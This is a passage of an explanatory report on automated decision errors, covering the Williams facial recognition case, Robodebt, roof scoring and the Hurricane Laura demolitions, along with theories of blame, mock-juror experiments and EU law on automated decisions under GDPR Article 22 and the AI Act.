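The detective must also attach a report on the match to any warrant request, including the original probe image, any edits to it, and anything that makes the match less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face. This would give a magistrate information that Williams's lawyers said was missing in his case. The report must also warn that a match is always false if the criminal has no photo in the database. But the warning on Williams's match didn't prevent his arrest, so the requirement for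 other evidence is likely to matter more than the warning.

The police also had to audit arrests and warrants that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028. The department's weekly reports to its civilian oversight board must include the number of searches and leads, but not how many leads turned out to be wrong. Without that number, the board can't work out how often the software points police towards an innocent person.

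### Wrongful arrests in other cities

The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight people in the United States had been wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. It found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people based on a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Eight is a minimum because defendants may never learn that police used the software. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many arrests followed a match.

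New York police made a similar mistake in 2025 while looking for a man who had exposed himself to a woman. According to The New York Times, a face search led them to a Brooklyn man, and the woman then picked him out of a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone's location data put him miles away. Police could have compared his height with her description before showing her his photo.

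Local news reports describe another case, which came to light in 2026. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used a face search to identify a Tennessee woman as a suspect in a bank fraud. A detective compared the bank's pictures with her driver's licence and social media photos and thought they showed the same person. She spent more than five months in jail. Bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

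Her photos could show the detective only that she looked like the suspect, which the software had already found. As with damage maps, a second look at the same kind of image was a poor substitute for different evidence, such as the bank records, which could show where she was.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The automated step divided a person's annual income by the number of fortnights in which they had supposedly earned it, then compared the average with the income they had reported.

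Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight she claimed benefits. The annual income and the division are both correct, but the error is treating the average as evidence of what she earned in a particular fortnight.

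Government staff used to investigate such mismatches, and could ask employers for payroll records before deciding that someone owed money. Under the scheme, staff did much less of this work, and recipients had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the records, the government could use the average to calculate a debt.

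This left the check to the people least able to do it. Some never received the letter, and others paid because they assumed the government was right. Officials could not tell from a missing reply whether the debt was real, but under the scheme it was a reason to go ahead.

Some later reviewers did find the error. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped using the method. Carney could set aside the debt under appeal, but he had no power over the thousands of others calculated the same way. An appeal system can therefore work well for the people who use it without stopping the faulty step.

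In November 2019, the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "crude and cruel". The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

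The Commission found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. Ministers and senior officials went ahead with the scheme, which promised large budget savings. People inside government had the information and the authority to stop it, so the recipients' difficulty in checking their debts does not fully explain the failure.

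Taxpayers have borne most of the cost of putting this right. The government refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in a class action. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a further claim based on evidence from the Royal Commission. Australia's public service commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached its code of conduct. The government accepted, at least in principle, nearly all of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, which included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions.

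### Roof scores and home insurance

US home insurers increasingly buy aerial images of the houses they cover, and software companies sell models that score each roof's condition. A low score can lead an insurer to demand repairs or refuse to renew the policy. The insurer's staff can check the image, and the owner can send photographs or pay for an inspection, but the insurer decides whether that evidence changes the outcome.

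The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a California homeowner had lost her insurance because her insurer said aerial images showed her roof had reached the end of its life. She paid for an independent inspection, which found that the roof would last another ten years. The insurer refused to reconsider and wouldn't let her see the images. It isn't clear whether a model or an employee first judged her roof. Either could have made the error, and in either case the appeal failed because the person with better evidence had no authority over the decision.

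An insurer can also have a financial reason to leave such errors alone. Suppose it makes $200 a year from insuring a house with a sound roof, and a bad roof adds $1,000 to the expected claims. If the probability that the roof is bad is p, the expected profit from renewing the policy is

profit = 200 − 1,000p

The insurer loses money on average when p, the chance of a bad roof, is above 20%. It would therefore do better to drop a house with a 25% chance of a bad roof, even though the roof is probably fine. If p is 50%, a perfect inspection would let the insurer keep an expected profit of $100, so it wouldn't pay $150 for one. The owner might pay that much, because losing the policy could cost her far more.

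These numbers don't account for customers an insurer may lose if it gets a reputation for unfair decisions, or for regulators, who could require insurers to consider an owner's inspection. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. The bulletin states that existing insurance law applies to decisions insurers make with AI, even if they bought the system from another company, and that insurers should keep records of how they test and oversee these systems. It doesn't set a maximum error rate for roof scores or give every homeowner a right to see the image, so an owner with a sound roof may still have trouble proving it.

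Individual disputes can't show how often roof scores are wrong, partly because an owner with a bad roof and a high score has no reason to complain. An insurer could measure how often scores are too high or too low by auditing a sample of roofs.

### Demolitions after Hurricane Laura

The Louisiana demolitions involved no model. After Hurricane Laura in August 2020, agencies in Lake Charles treated drone images as an adequate substitute for an inspector on the ground. According to *Now you see it, Now you don't*, people mislabelled some damage, which led to the demolition of houses that owners could have repaired.

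That account cites *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024), a study by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body. The study's chapter on lessons learned discusses remote inspections more generally. Local officials told the committee that "inadequate and inaccurate remote inspections" had caused complications, costs and delays.

The pandemic helps explain why nobody made the usual visits. The National Academies reports that FEMA moved damage assessments and help with applications from in-person to remote, and that some Louisiana residents didn't receive money they were eligible for. Where insurance adjusters and FEMA staff couldn't visit, they used photographs from owners. People disagreed sharply about whether this helped or hindered claims.

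FEMA also assessed damage by phone. SBP, a charity that rebuilds homes after disasters, compared FEMA's awards in two badly hit Louisiana postcodes with aerial images and found that the awards often didn't match the visible damage (*What FEMA's COVID-19 Changes Could Mean for Winter Storm Recovery*). One homeowner received $3,794.43 on the basis of answers given over the phone. On average, survivors of Hurricane Laura received less than half as much as survivors of Hurricane Michael in Florida, although SBP considered the two storms similar.

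The comparison between storms is weak evidence of error, because homes, insurance and eligibility may have differed. The mismatch between individual awards and images is stronger evidence. It also shows that an image's value depends on its use. Aerial images helped SBP find awards that looked wrong, because they contained information that a phone call had missed. Drone images were a poor basis for demolition decisions, which depended on damage that might not be visible from above.

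*Now you see it, Now you don't* says that the mistakes were costly for the agencies as well as the owners. It doesn't say how many houses were demolished, who approved the demolitions or whether anyone compensated the owners. The committee relied largely on discussions with officials and community leaders, including 30 people in Louisiana, which are more useful for identifying problems than for counting them.

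In response, local officials said they intended to stop using virtual inspections. Requiring a visit before any demolition would also prevent the same mistake, and agencies could still use remote images to find the worst-hit streets.

The process failed at the hand-off, where a judgment about what was visible from above became a decision about whether a house could be saved. Having a model read the same images wouldn't have solved that problem.

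### Why the later checks didn't work

In the experiments described earlier, people often followed a wrong suggestion even when the evidence in front of them contradicted it. In these four cases, someone usually had to get the useful evidence from somewhere else.

| Case | Evidence that could have revealed the error | Was there time to get it? | Who could have stopped the decision? | Reason to question the result |
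|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | Evidence of where Williams was during the theft | Yes, more than a year passed before the arrest | The detective, supervisors or the magistrate | Weak, because the line-up seemed to confirm the match |
| Robodebt | Payroll records for each fortnight | Yes, many debts were years old | Officials and ministers, while tribunals could stop single debts | Legal warnings, but the budget relied on the savings |
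| Home insurance | An inspection of the roof | Usually, before the policy ended | The insurer | Weak if dropping the house cost less than checking |
| Hurricane Laura | A visit by a building inspector | Probably, for houses that posed no immediate danger | The agencies responsible for demolition | Weak, because they assumed the images were good enough |

Lack of time explains little about why these checks failed. Louisiana officials and community leaders told the National Academies in late 2022, more than two years after Laura, that demolition was still under way. Some houses must have been too dangerous to leave standing, but others could have waited for an inspector. Software reviewers who face twice as many changes do lack time, and extra staff might solve that problem. Extra staff wouldn't have helped Williams if they had only compared his face with the video again.

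Authority often lay with the wrong people. The homeowner in California had an inspector's report but couldn't change the insurer's decision, and Carney could cancel one debt but couldn't stop the use of the method that produced it. In Detroit, by contrast, the detective, his supervisors and the magistrate could each have stopped the arrest, so giving one more person a veto would have done little without a requirement to find other evidence.

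Mistakes also mainly harmed people other than those making the decisions. Williams went to jail, welfare recipients paid money they didn't owe, and homeowners lost their insurance or their houses. The institutions later paid for some of this harm through lawsuits and compensation, but in Australia this took years, and most of the money came from taxpayers rather than from the officials who had kept the scheme going.

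## Who is blamed: arguments and experiments

Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000, but neither the city nor the officers he sued admitted liability. When several people and a model contribute to a harmful result, it can be unclear who deserves the blame. Experiments can show whom people blame, but they can't settle whether that blame is deserved.

### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it can be hard to tell who is responsible for the result. He argued that individual officials could still be responsible for their own contributions, and he didn't think the blame should automatically go to whoever was in charge.

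Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. She saw the many authors of a large program as one barrier to accountability, and she identified three others: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own their software while refusing liability for it.

A damage map can be wrong even when nobody has done a bad job. Suppose it depends on six contributors, from the drone crew to the emergency manager, and each gets their part right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and any one error makes the map wrong, about 26% of maps will be wrong. It would be harsh to single out the person who made the error in one of those cases, but it is reasonable to ask whoever chose to rely on the process why they accepted that failure rate.

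### Whether learning systems leave a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning systems create a "responsibility gap". People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person could have predicted or controlled what it did. A learning system can act on patterns that nobody chose or foresaw. If nobody had enough control over its behaviour, he argued, nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

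Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts the replies by whether they accept that responsibility gaps exist and whether they treat them as worrying. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* denies that they exist, arguing that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also concludes that autonomous AI causes no gap. Some philosophers go further and say that harm from AI usually has too many responsible parties rather than too few.

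Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but thinks some are welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* concerns choices where every option wrongs someone, as when a manager has one rescue crew and two streets of collapsed buildings. Letting a machine choose could spare her a heavy moral burden. The argument has little bearing on a model that only labels buildings, because whether a house is damaged is a question of fact, but it would matter more if software also ranked the streets for rescue.

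For damage maps, Matthias's argument is much stronger for single labels than for error rates. Nobody at the agency could have predicted that the model would label a particular damaged house intact. But they could have measured how often it makes that kind of mistake, and visited some unflagged houses to limit the harm. A new disaster may make the old error rates useless, as happened with several models described earlier, but the agency can know that too. Releasing a map with an unknown error rate and treating it as reliable is an ordinary human decision, and the people who make it can be held responsible.

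### The person nearest the accident

Elish (2019) worries more that blame will fall on the wrong person than that it will disappear. *Moral Crumple Zones* compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", an operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

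Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. The backup pipes were useless because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, and the indirect one they used was wrong. They thought there was too much water, so they turned off the remaining emergency pumps.

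The operators made the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But she objects that early news reports concentrated on their error and paid much less attention to the control room's poor design or to managers who had left the blocked pipe unrepaired for weeks. Even the presidential commission, which described wider problems at the plant, wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

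Sometimes an organisation blames the operator while defending its own product. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Boeing first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators later found a design flaw in the automated flight controls. They also found that Boeing had misled the US regulator about those controls, so pilots' training materials included too little about them.

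Not everyone at the end of an automated process is a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues say that a person might legitimately be held responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The Detroit detective seems to have had all four, since he could have looked for evidence of where Williams was. An analyst told to check 10,000 damage labels in an eight-hour day has less than three seconds for each, so if she misses a damaged house, the person who set that workload deserves more blame than she does.

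### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a way to judge whether people have enough control over an automated system to be responsible for it. Their account builds on the idea of "meaningful human control", which came from debates about autonomous weapons, and sets two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Managers use a damage map because they want to help people whose homes are unsafe. A model that uses only images of roofs gives the same label to a sound house and one with cracked columns, so on its own it doesn't track what the managers care about.

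But the condition applies to the whole process, including the people in it. The Florida researchers withheld the Dekle Beach labels when they saw that the image was too poor, so the process responded to a fact that the model had missed. An agency that sends crews to some unflagged streets can also make up for some of what the model misses.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can and can't do, and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. The researchers who inspected the Florida labels probably met it. An agency might not meet it if its manager signs off every map without knowing how much damage the model tends to miss. This is a real possibility, because the practitioners trained on the Florida system hardly asked about its accuracy.

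Neither condition requires a person to approve every label. This makes the account more useful for large jobs than a rule that somebody must look at each case, which an agency can satisfy with a few seconds of clicking. Its weakness is that it sets no threshold for how many damaged houses a map can miss before it stops tracking the managers' reasons, or for how well a manager has to understand the model. Also, the only person who understands the system might be a developer with no say in whether the agency releases the map.

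### Whether oversight makes bad tools acceptable

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green reviewed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Green concluded that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, which lets governments keep using faulty tools and shifts the blame for failures to frontline staff.

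Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud shows why this is a serious objection. It accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that they often didn't check, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of the fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed, but even if human review caused the whole improvement, it is unacceptable for 44% of accusations to be wrong. Michigan settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every fraud finding, but on these figures that alone would not have been enough.

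Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review both. For a damage map, the agency could plant known errors among the labels and report how many its reviewers caught.

Crootof and colleagues agree that lawmakers often carelessly add a person to an automated process, but they list correcting errors as only one of nine roles that person can play. The roles can overlap.

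| Role | What the person is there to do | Example from damage mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias or results that don't suit the case | Relabel a damaged house marked "intact" |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Withhold labels made from a poor image |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explain to a family why it got no grant |
| Dignitary | Treat the people affected with respect | Hear the family before refusing the grant |
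| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Sign the map before its release |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks of automation | Appear in the procedure as "human reviewer" |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Delay a demolition order by a day |
| Warm body | Keep a job | Stay employed as an image analyst |
| Interface | Help others use the system | Read the results to callers |

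This is a good argument against removing the person whenever she fails to improve accuracy, since a caseworker who never changes a label may still help a family understand a refusal and challenge it. It is a weaker reply to Green, because an agency can still advertise a stand-in as a safeguard. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, so adding a person may make a decision look better without improving it. They recommend that rules state which role the person has. If the role is corrective, she must be able to change the result.

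*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that many failures in these arrangements are outside the person's control, and warns against making that person a scapegoat. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider proposes shifting liability from that person towards the people who make earlier design choices. Both assume that the person at the end tends to get too much of the blame, an assumption that experiments can test.

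### Shared errors in cars

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people to judge crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a monitor who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the monitor wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the monitor did nothing, so both made a mistake.

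In the first study, 786 US participants recruited online used 100-point scales to rate how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings followed the same pattern, so the researchers combined them. These are the average ratings when both drivers made a mistake.

| Main driver | Monitor | Blame for the main driver | Blame for the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Machine | 78 | 53 |
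| Machine | Person | 57 | 73 |
| Person | Person | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

When a person and a machine both failed, participants blamed the person more, whichever of them was driving. A machine that wrongly swerved while the person was on a safe course got a rating of 84, and a person who did the same got 87, so participants weren't simply lenient towards machines. They also rated people and machines as equally competent, which means a low opinion of the machine's ability doesn't explain why they blamed the person more when both failed.

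In a second study, with 779 participants, the machine's blame rating was 76 when it drove alone and 60 when a human monitor also failed to act. The person's rating was 33 as a passenger in the fully automated car and 70 as the monitor. Making the person a monitor who failed to catch the error therefore reduced the machine's blame somewhat and increased the person's by much more.

This resembles a case in which a model labels a damaged house "intact" and a reviewer does not correct it. If people react the same way, they will blame the reviewer more than the model or its maker. Awad and colleagues worry that juries with this tendency would put too little pressure on carmakers to improve their designs.

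However, the result may not apply to a late inspection, which has a longer and less obvious chain of causes than the short, simplified stories about a death that participants read. In a third study, where the drivers had to choose whether to hit one pedestrian or five, the gap between people and machines disappeared.

People may also judge machines more harshly than humans before anything has gone wrong. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women told interviewers that they could accept a radiologist missing a cancer much more easily than an AI missing one, because people make mistakes and technology shouldn't. This doesn't conflict with Awad's findings, because the women were discussing what they would tolerate from a screening programme, while Awad's participants divided blame after a death. A patient could demand near-perfect AI and still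 blame the radiologist for failing to correct its error.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

In the car experiments, the person and the machine made the same mistake. Researchers have also studied cases in which a doctor disagrees with an AI system and is wrong.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care. When it recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

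In a 2025 experiment, 1,334 US adults judged whether a radiologist who missed an abnormality was liable (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). They were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had found the abnormality. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without AI (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

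Participants judged the radiologist less severely when they were told how often the AI was wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. One measure of this is the false discovery rate, the share of a model's flags that are wrong (1 minus precision). In the first invented damage table, 54 of the 97 flagged buildings were intact, a false discovery rate of 56%. A reviewer can reasonably dismiss a flag from that model, even if the building later turns out to be damaged.

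This information should affect the judgment because it helps show whether the reviewer was careless. Without it, a lawsuit over a missed abnormality draws attention to the one flag the radiologist wrongly dismissed and away from all the false flags she rightly dismissed. But a high false discovery rate doesn't excuse her if she never looked at the image.

A follow-up in 2026 used the same hypothetical case but varied how the radiologist worked. In both versions, an AI system flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found the radiologist at fault when she read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when she read it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it.

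The patient's outcome was equally bad in both versions, so the jurors were responding to the way she had worked. Their response is defensible because her first reading was independent of the AI. But the extra reading takes time, which a hospital may have bought the software to save. The first reading could also become a way to look careful, a quick glance that satisfies a jury without helping the patient.

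These studies used hypothetical cases. Real jurors hear from expert witnesses and discuss the evidence with each other, which could strengthen or weaken the effects.

### Whether fear of blame makes reviewers defer

If disagreeing with a model is riskier than agreeing with it, reviewers have a reason to go along with it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors in the earlier experiment were less likely to find the radiologist liable when she had agreed with the AI than when she had disagreed.

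For a damage map, this incentive would work differently on flagged and unflagged buildings. Suppose a reviewer thinks a flagged house has only a 10% chance of being damaged, and she expects 50 units of blame for wrongly dismissing the flag and 2 for passing on a false alarm. Her expected blame is 5 units if she dismisses the flag and 1.8 if she passes it on, so she will pass it on even though she is 90% sure it's wrong. The agency will probably waste a visit, which may be acceptable.

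When the model does not flag a building, the reviewer agrees with it by leaving the "intact" label alone. If the building turns out to be damaged, she can point out that the model missed the damage too. Fear of blame therefore gives her little reason to search for missed damage, even though missing damage is the more harmful error for most disaster agencies.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers feel this pressure. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Only four said they looked less carefully at scans the AI had marked negative, but people may not notice or admit doing this. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful result,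 and another 41% wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

People who worry may not change their decisions. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, comes closer to testing whether decisions change. Without AI, radiologists missed 2.7% of the abnormal cases. When the AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented its results. The false alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality.

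The researchers varied whether the AI's result would stay in the patient's record. Radiologists raised fewer false alarms when told it would be deleted, as one would expect if they feared a lawyer might later find that they had disagreed with the AI. The effect was small, at most 5.5 percentage points, while wrong AI results increased false alarms by at least 29 points. Most of the deference in this study must therefore have had some other cause, such as trust in the AI.

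Deleting the model's output would be a poor remedy because investigators need it to find out what went wrong. An agency could keep the output and add the model's error rates and the reviewer's reason for disagreeing. If a flag she dismissed later turned out to be right, anyone judging her would see what she knew at the time.

### Whom people should blame

The ratings in these experiments help predict how the public or a jury will react, but they don't show that the reactions are fair. For example, Awad's participants gave a passenger with no control over the car 33 points out of 100, a rating few people would defend as what the passenger deserved.

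The four requirements that Crootof and colleagues set for a responsible decision-maker are a better guide. If a map shows a collapsed house as intact, a reviewer who had an hour to check it and ignored a fire crew's report of the collapse deserves blame. A reviewer who had three seconds and the same overhead image as the model probably doesn't. Attention should then turn to the manager who set the pace, and to the developer if he knew that the model often missed such houses and didn't tell the manager.

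An agency can work out much of this before a disaster by writing down who may stop a map's release, what evidence that person will have besides the image, and how long they will have to look at it. If nobody can stop the release, there is no other evidence, and the map gets only three seconds of review, the agency's leaders have chosen to use an unchecked map and should answer for its mistakes.

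## How the law divides responsibility

Courts and regulators often ask whether a model only prepared a decision or in effect made it. An agency partly answers this question when it decides in advance who can stop a map's release. The agency will usually say that a manager signed the decision, so the model only prepared it. If courts or regulators accept this answer, stricter rules on automated decisions may not apply, and there may be no duty to explain the label to the family it affected.

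### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include safeguards.

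In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide how the law applies when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

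The court rejected that division. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a person's creditworthiness. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it significantly affected the woman because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, which Article 22 prohibits unless an exception applies.

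The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't have the information. A similar gap can open wherever one party passes a result to another. For example, an emergency manager who refuses a grant because of a damage label may not know which image the model used. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that, after the judgment, the credit agency must comply with Article 22, not just the lender.

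Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the ruling rested on a factual finding that banks almost always followed a low score, which made the score a decision. The same score might fall outside Article 22 if banks often departed from it.

That finding can be hard to make in other settings, because high agreement doesn't prove that people follow the model blindly. Suppose a model labels 1,000 houses and gets 950 right. A caseworker who examines every house and corrects every error still agrees with the model 95% of the time, close to the 100% of a caseworker who never looks. A court would learn more from the corrections caseworkers make, or from how often they catch errors planted as a test, than from the agreement rate.

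No EU court is known to have applied Article 22 to a damage map. The strongest case for applying it would be a public grant that depends on the damage label for one house. The label is linked to the owner through the address, and losing the grant would affect her significantly. If officials almost always followed the label, the agency would have trouble arguing that it only helped them prepare a decision. The agency could reply that the model assesses a house, whereas SCHUFA's score assessed a person. This reply may fail because Article 22 covers automated processing of personal data in general, but the court in SCHUFA didn't have to consider it. A count of damaged buildings per district is much less likely to be covered, because it isn't a decision about anyone in particular.

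### What the affected person can find out

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know how it was made. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that she was creditworthy, which contradicted the actual assessment.

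The CJEU ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her data the company had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

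A comparable explanation for a family refused a rebuilding grant might include the date of the image, the outline the model used for their house, and the fact that a label of "major damage" would have qualified them. They could then check whether the outline included a neighbour's garage or the image showed only the undamaged side of the roof, which an account of the network's layers would not help them do.

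Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person can see. The CJEU also found that an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR.

The woman won her right to an explanation slowly. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company owed her better information, but she was still trying to enforce that decision more than five years later, which is longer than a family in temporary housing can wait. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules, which can include lost money, but they first need to find out that a breach occurred.

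### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The dispute was over the exception for contracts, which applies only if the automated decision is necessary for the contract. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that the proposal would let a company use the design of its own service to justify automating a decision, even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), the digital rights group she works for, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

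EU governments soon dropped the idea, leaving it out of their first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. In June 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, listed more than a dozen planned changes to the GDPR in *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), none of them to Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, and a summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to Article 22 either.

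The Council's position isn't law. The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), and the two institutions must then agree on a text. Until they do, Article 22 and the two judgments still apply.

Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under another part of the Council's text, the same data might count as personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. In mapping, a contractor that received only numbered image tiles might then fall outside the GDPR, but one that received coordinates or street addresses probably wouldn't, since it could often look up who lives there.

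### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions about individuals, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system "high-risk", including some in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. The provider, usually the developer, must test and document a high-risk system, and the deployer, the organisation using it, also has duties.

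Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers four kinds of work. The examples in the middle column come from the Act's introductory text.

| Exempt work | Example given with the Act | Possible example in damage mapping |
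|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories | Removing duplicate images |
| Improving work a person has finished | Polishing the language of a draft | Correcting street names in an inspector's report |
| Detecting departures from past decisions | Flagging grades that don't fit a teacher's usual pattern | Flagging an inspector's unusually low damage grades for review |
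| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing or translating files | Grouping images by neighbourhood |

Being a bounded step doesn't make damage labelling procedural or preparatory in this sense. Translating a file leaves the assessment to the official who reads it, but labelling a house "destroyed" is itself an assessment and may leave the official who receives the label with nothing to assess. The better test is whether the label could change what happens to someone, which it could in most of the deployments described earlier.

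The Act also withdraws the exemption from any listed system that profiles people, however minor its role. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation, health or behaviour. A model that only labels roofs probably doesn't do this, but one that combined each roof's label with the household's income to choose who gets money almost certainly would. GiveDirectly combined damage and poverty data for whole neighbourhoods in the United States, which makes profiling of individuals less likely, though its partner's list of app users might make this less clear.

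Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasons before selling or releasing the system and show them to a regulator on request. The 2024 Act also requires them to register the system in an EU database. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed removing this duty. Without registration, a regulator would have to find out about a system some other way before it could ask why the provider considered it exempt.

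The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, and the Commission missed that deadline. Guidelines could help with borderline cases such as damage labels, but they don't bind the courts, and the CJEU could interpret the exemption differently.

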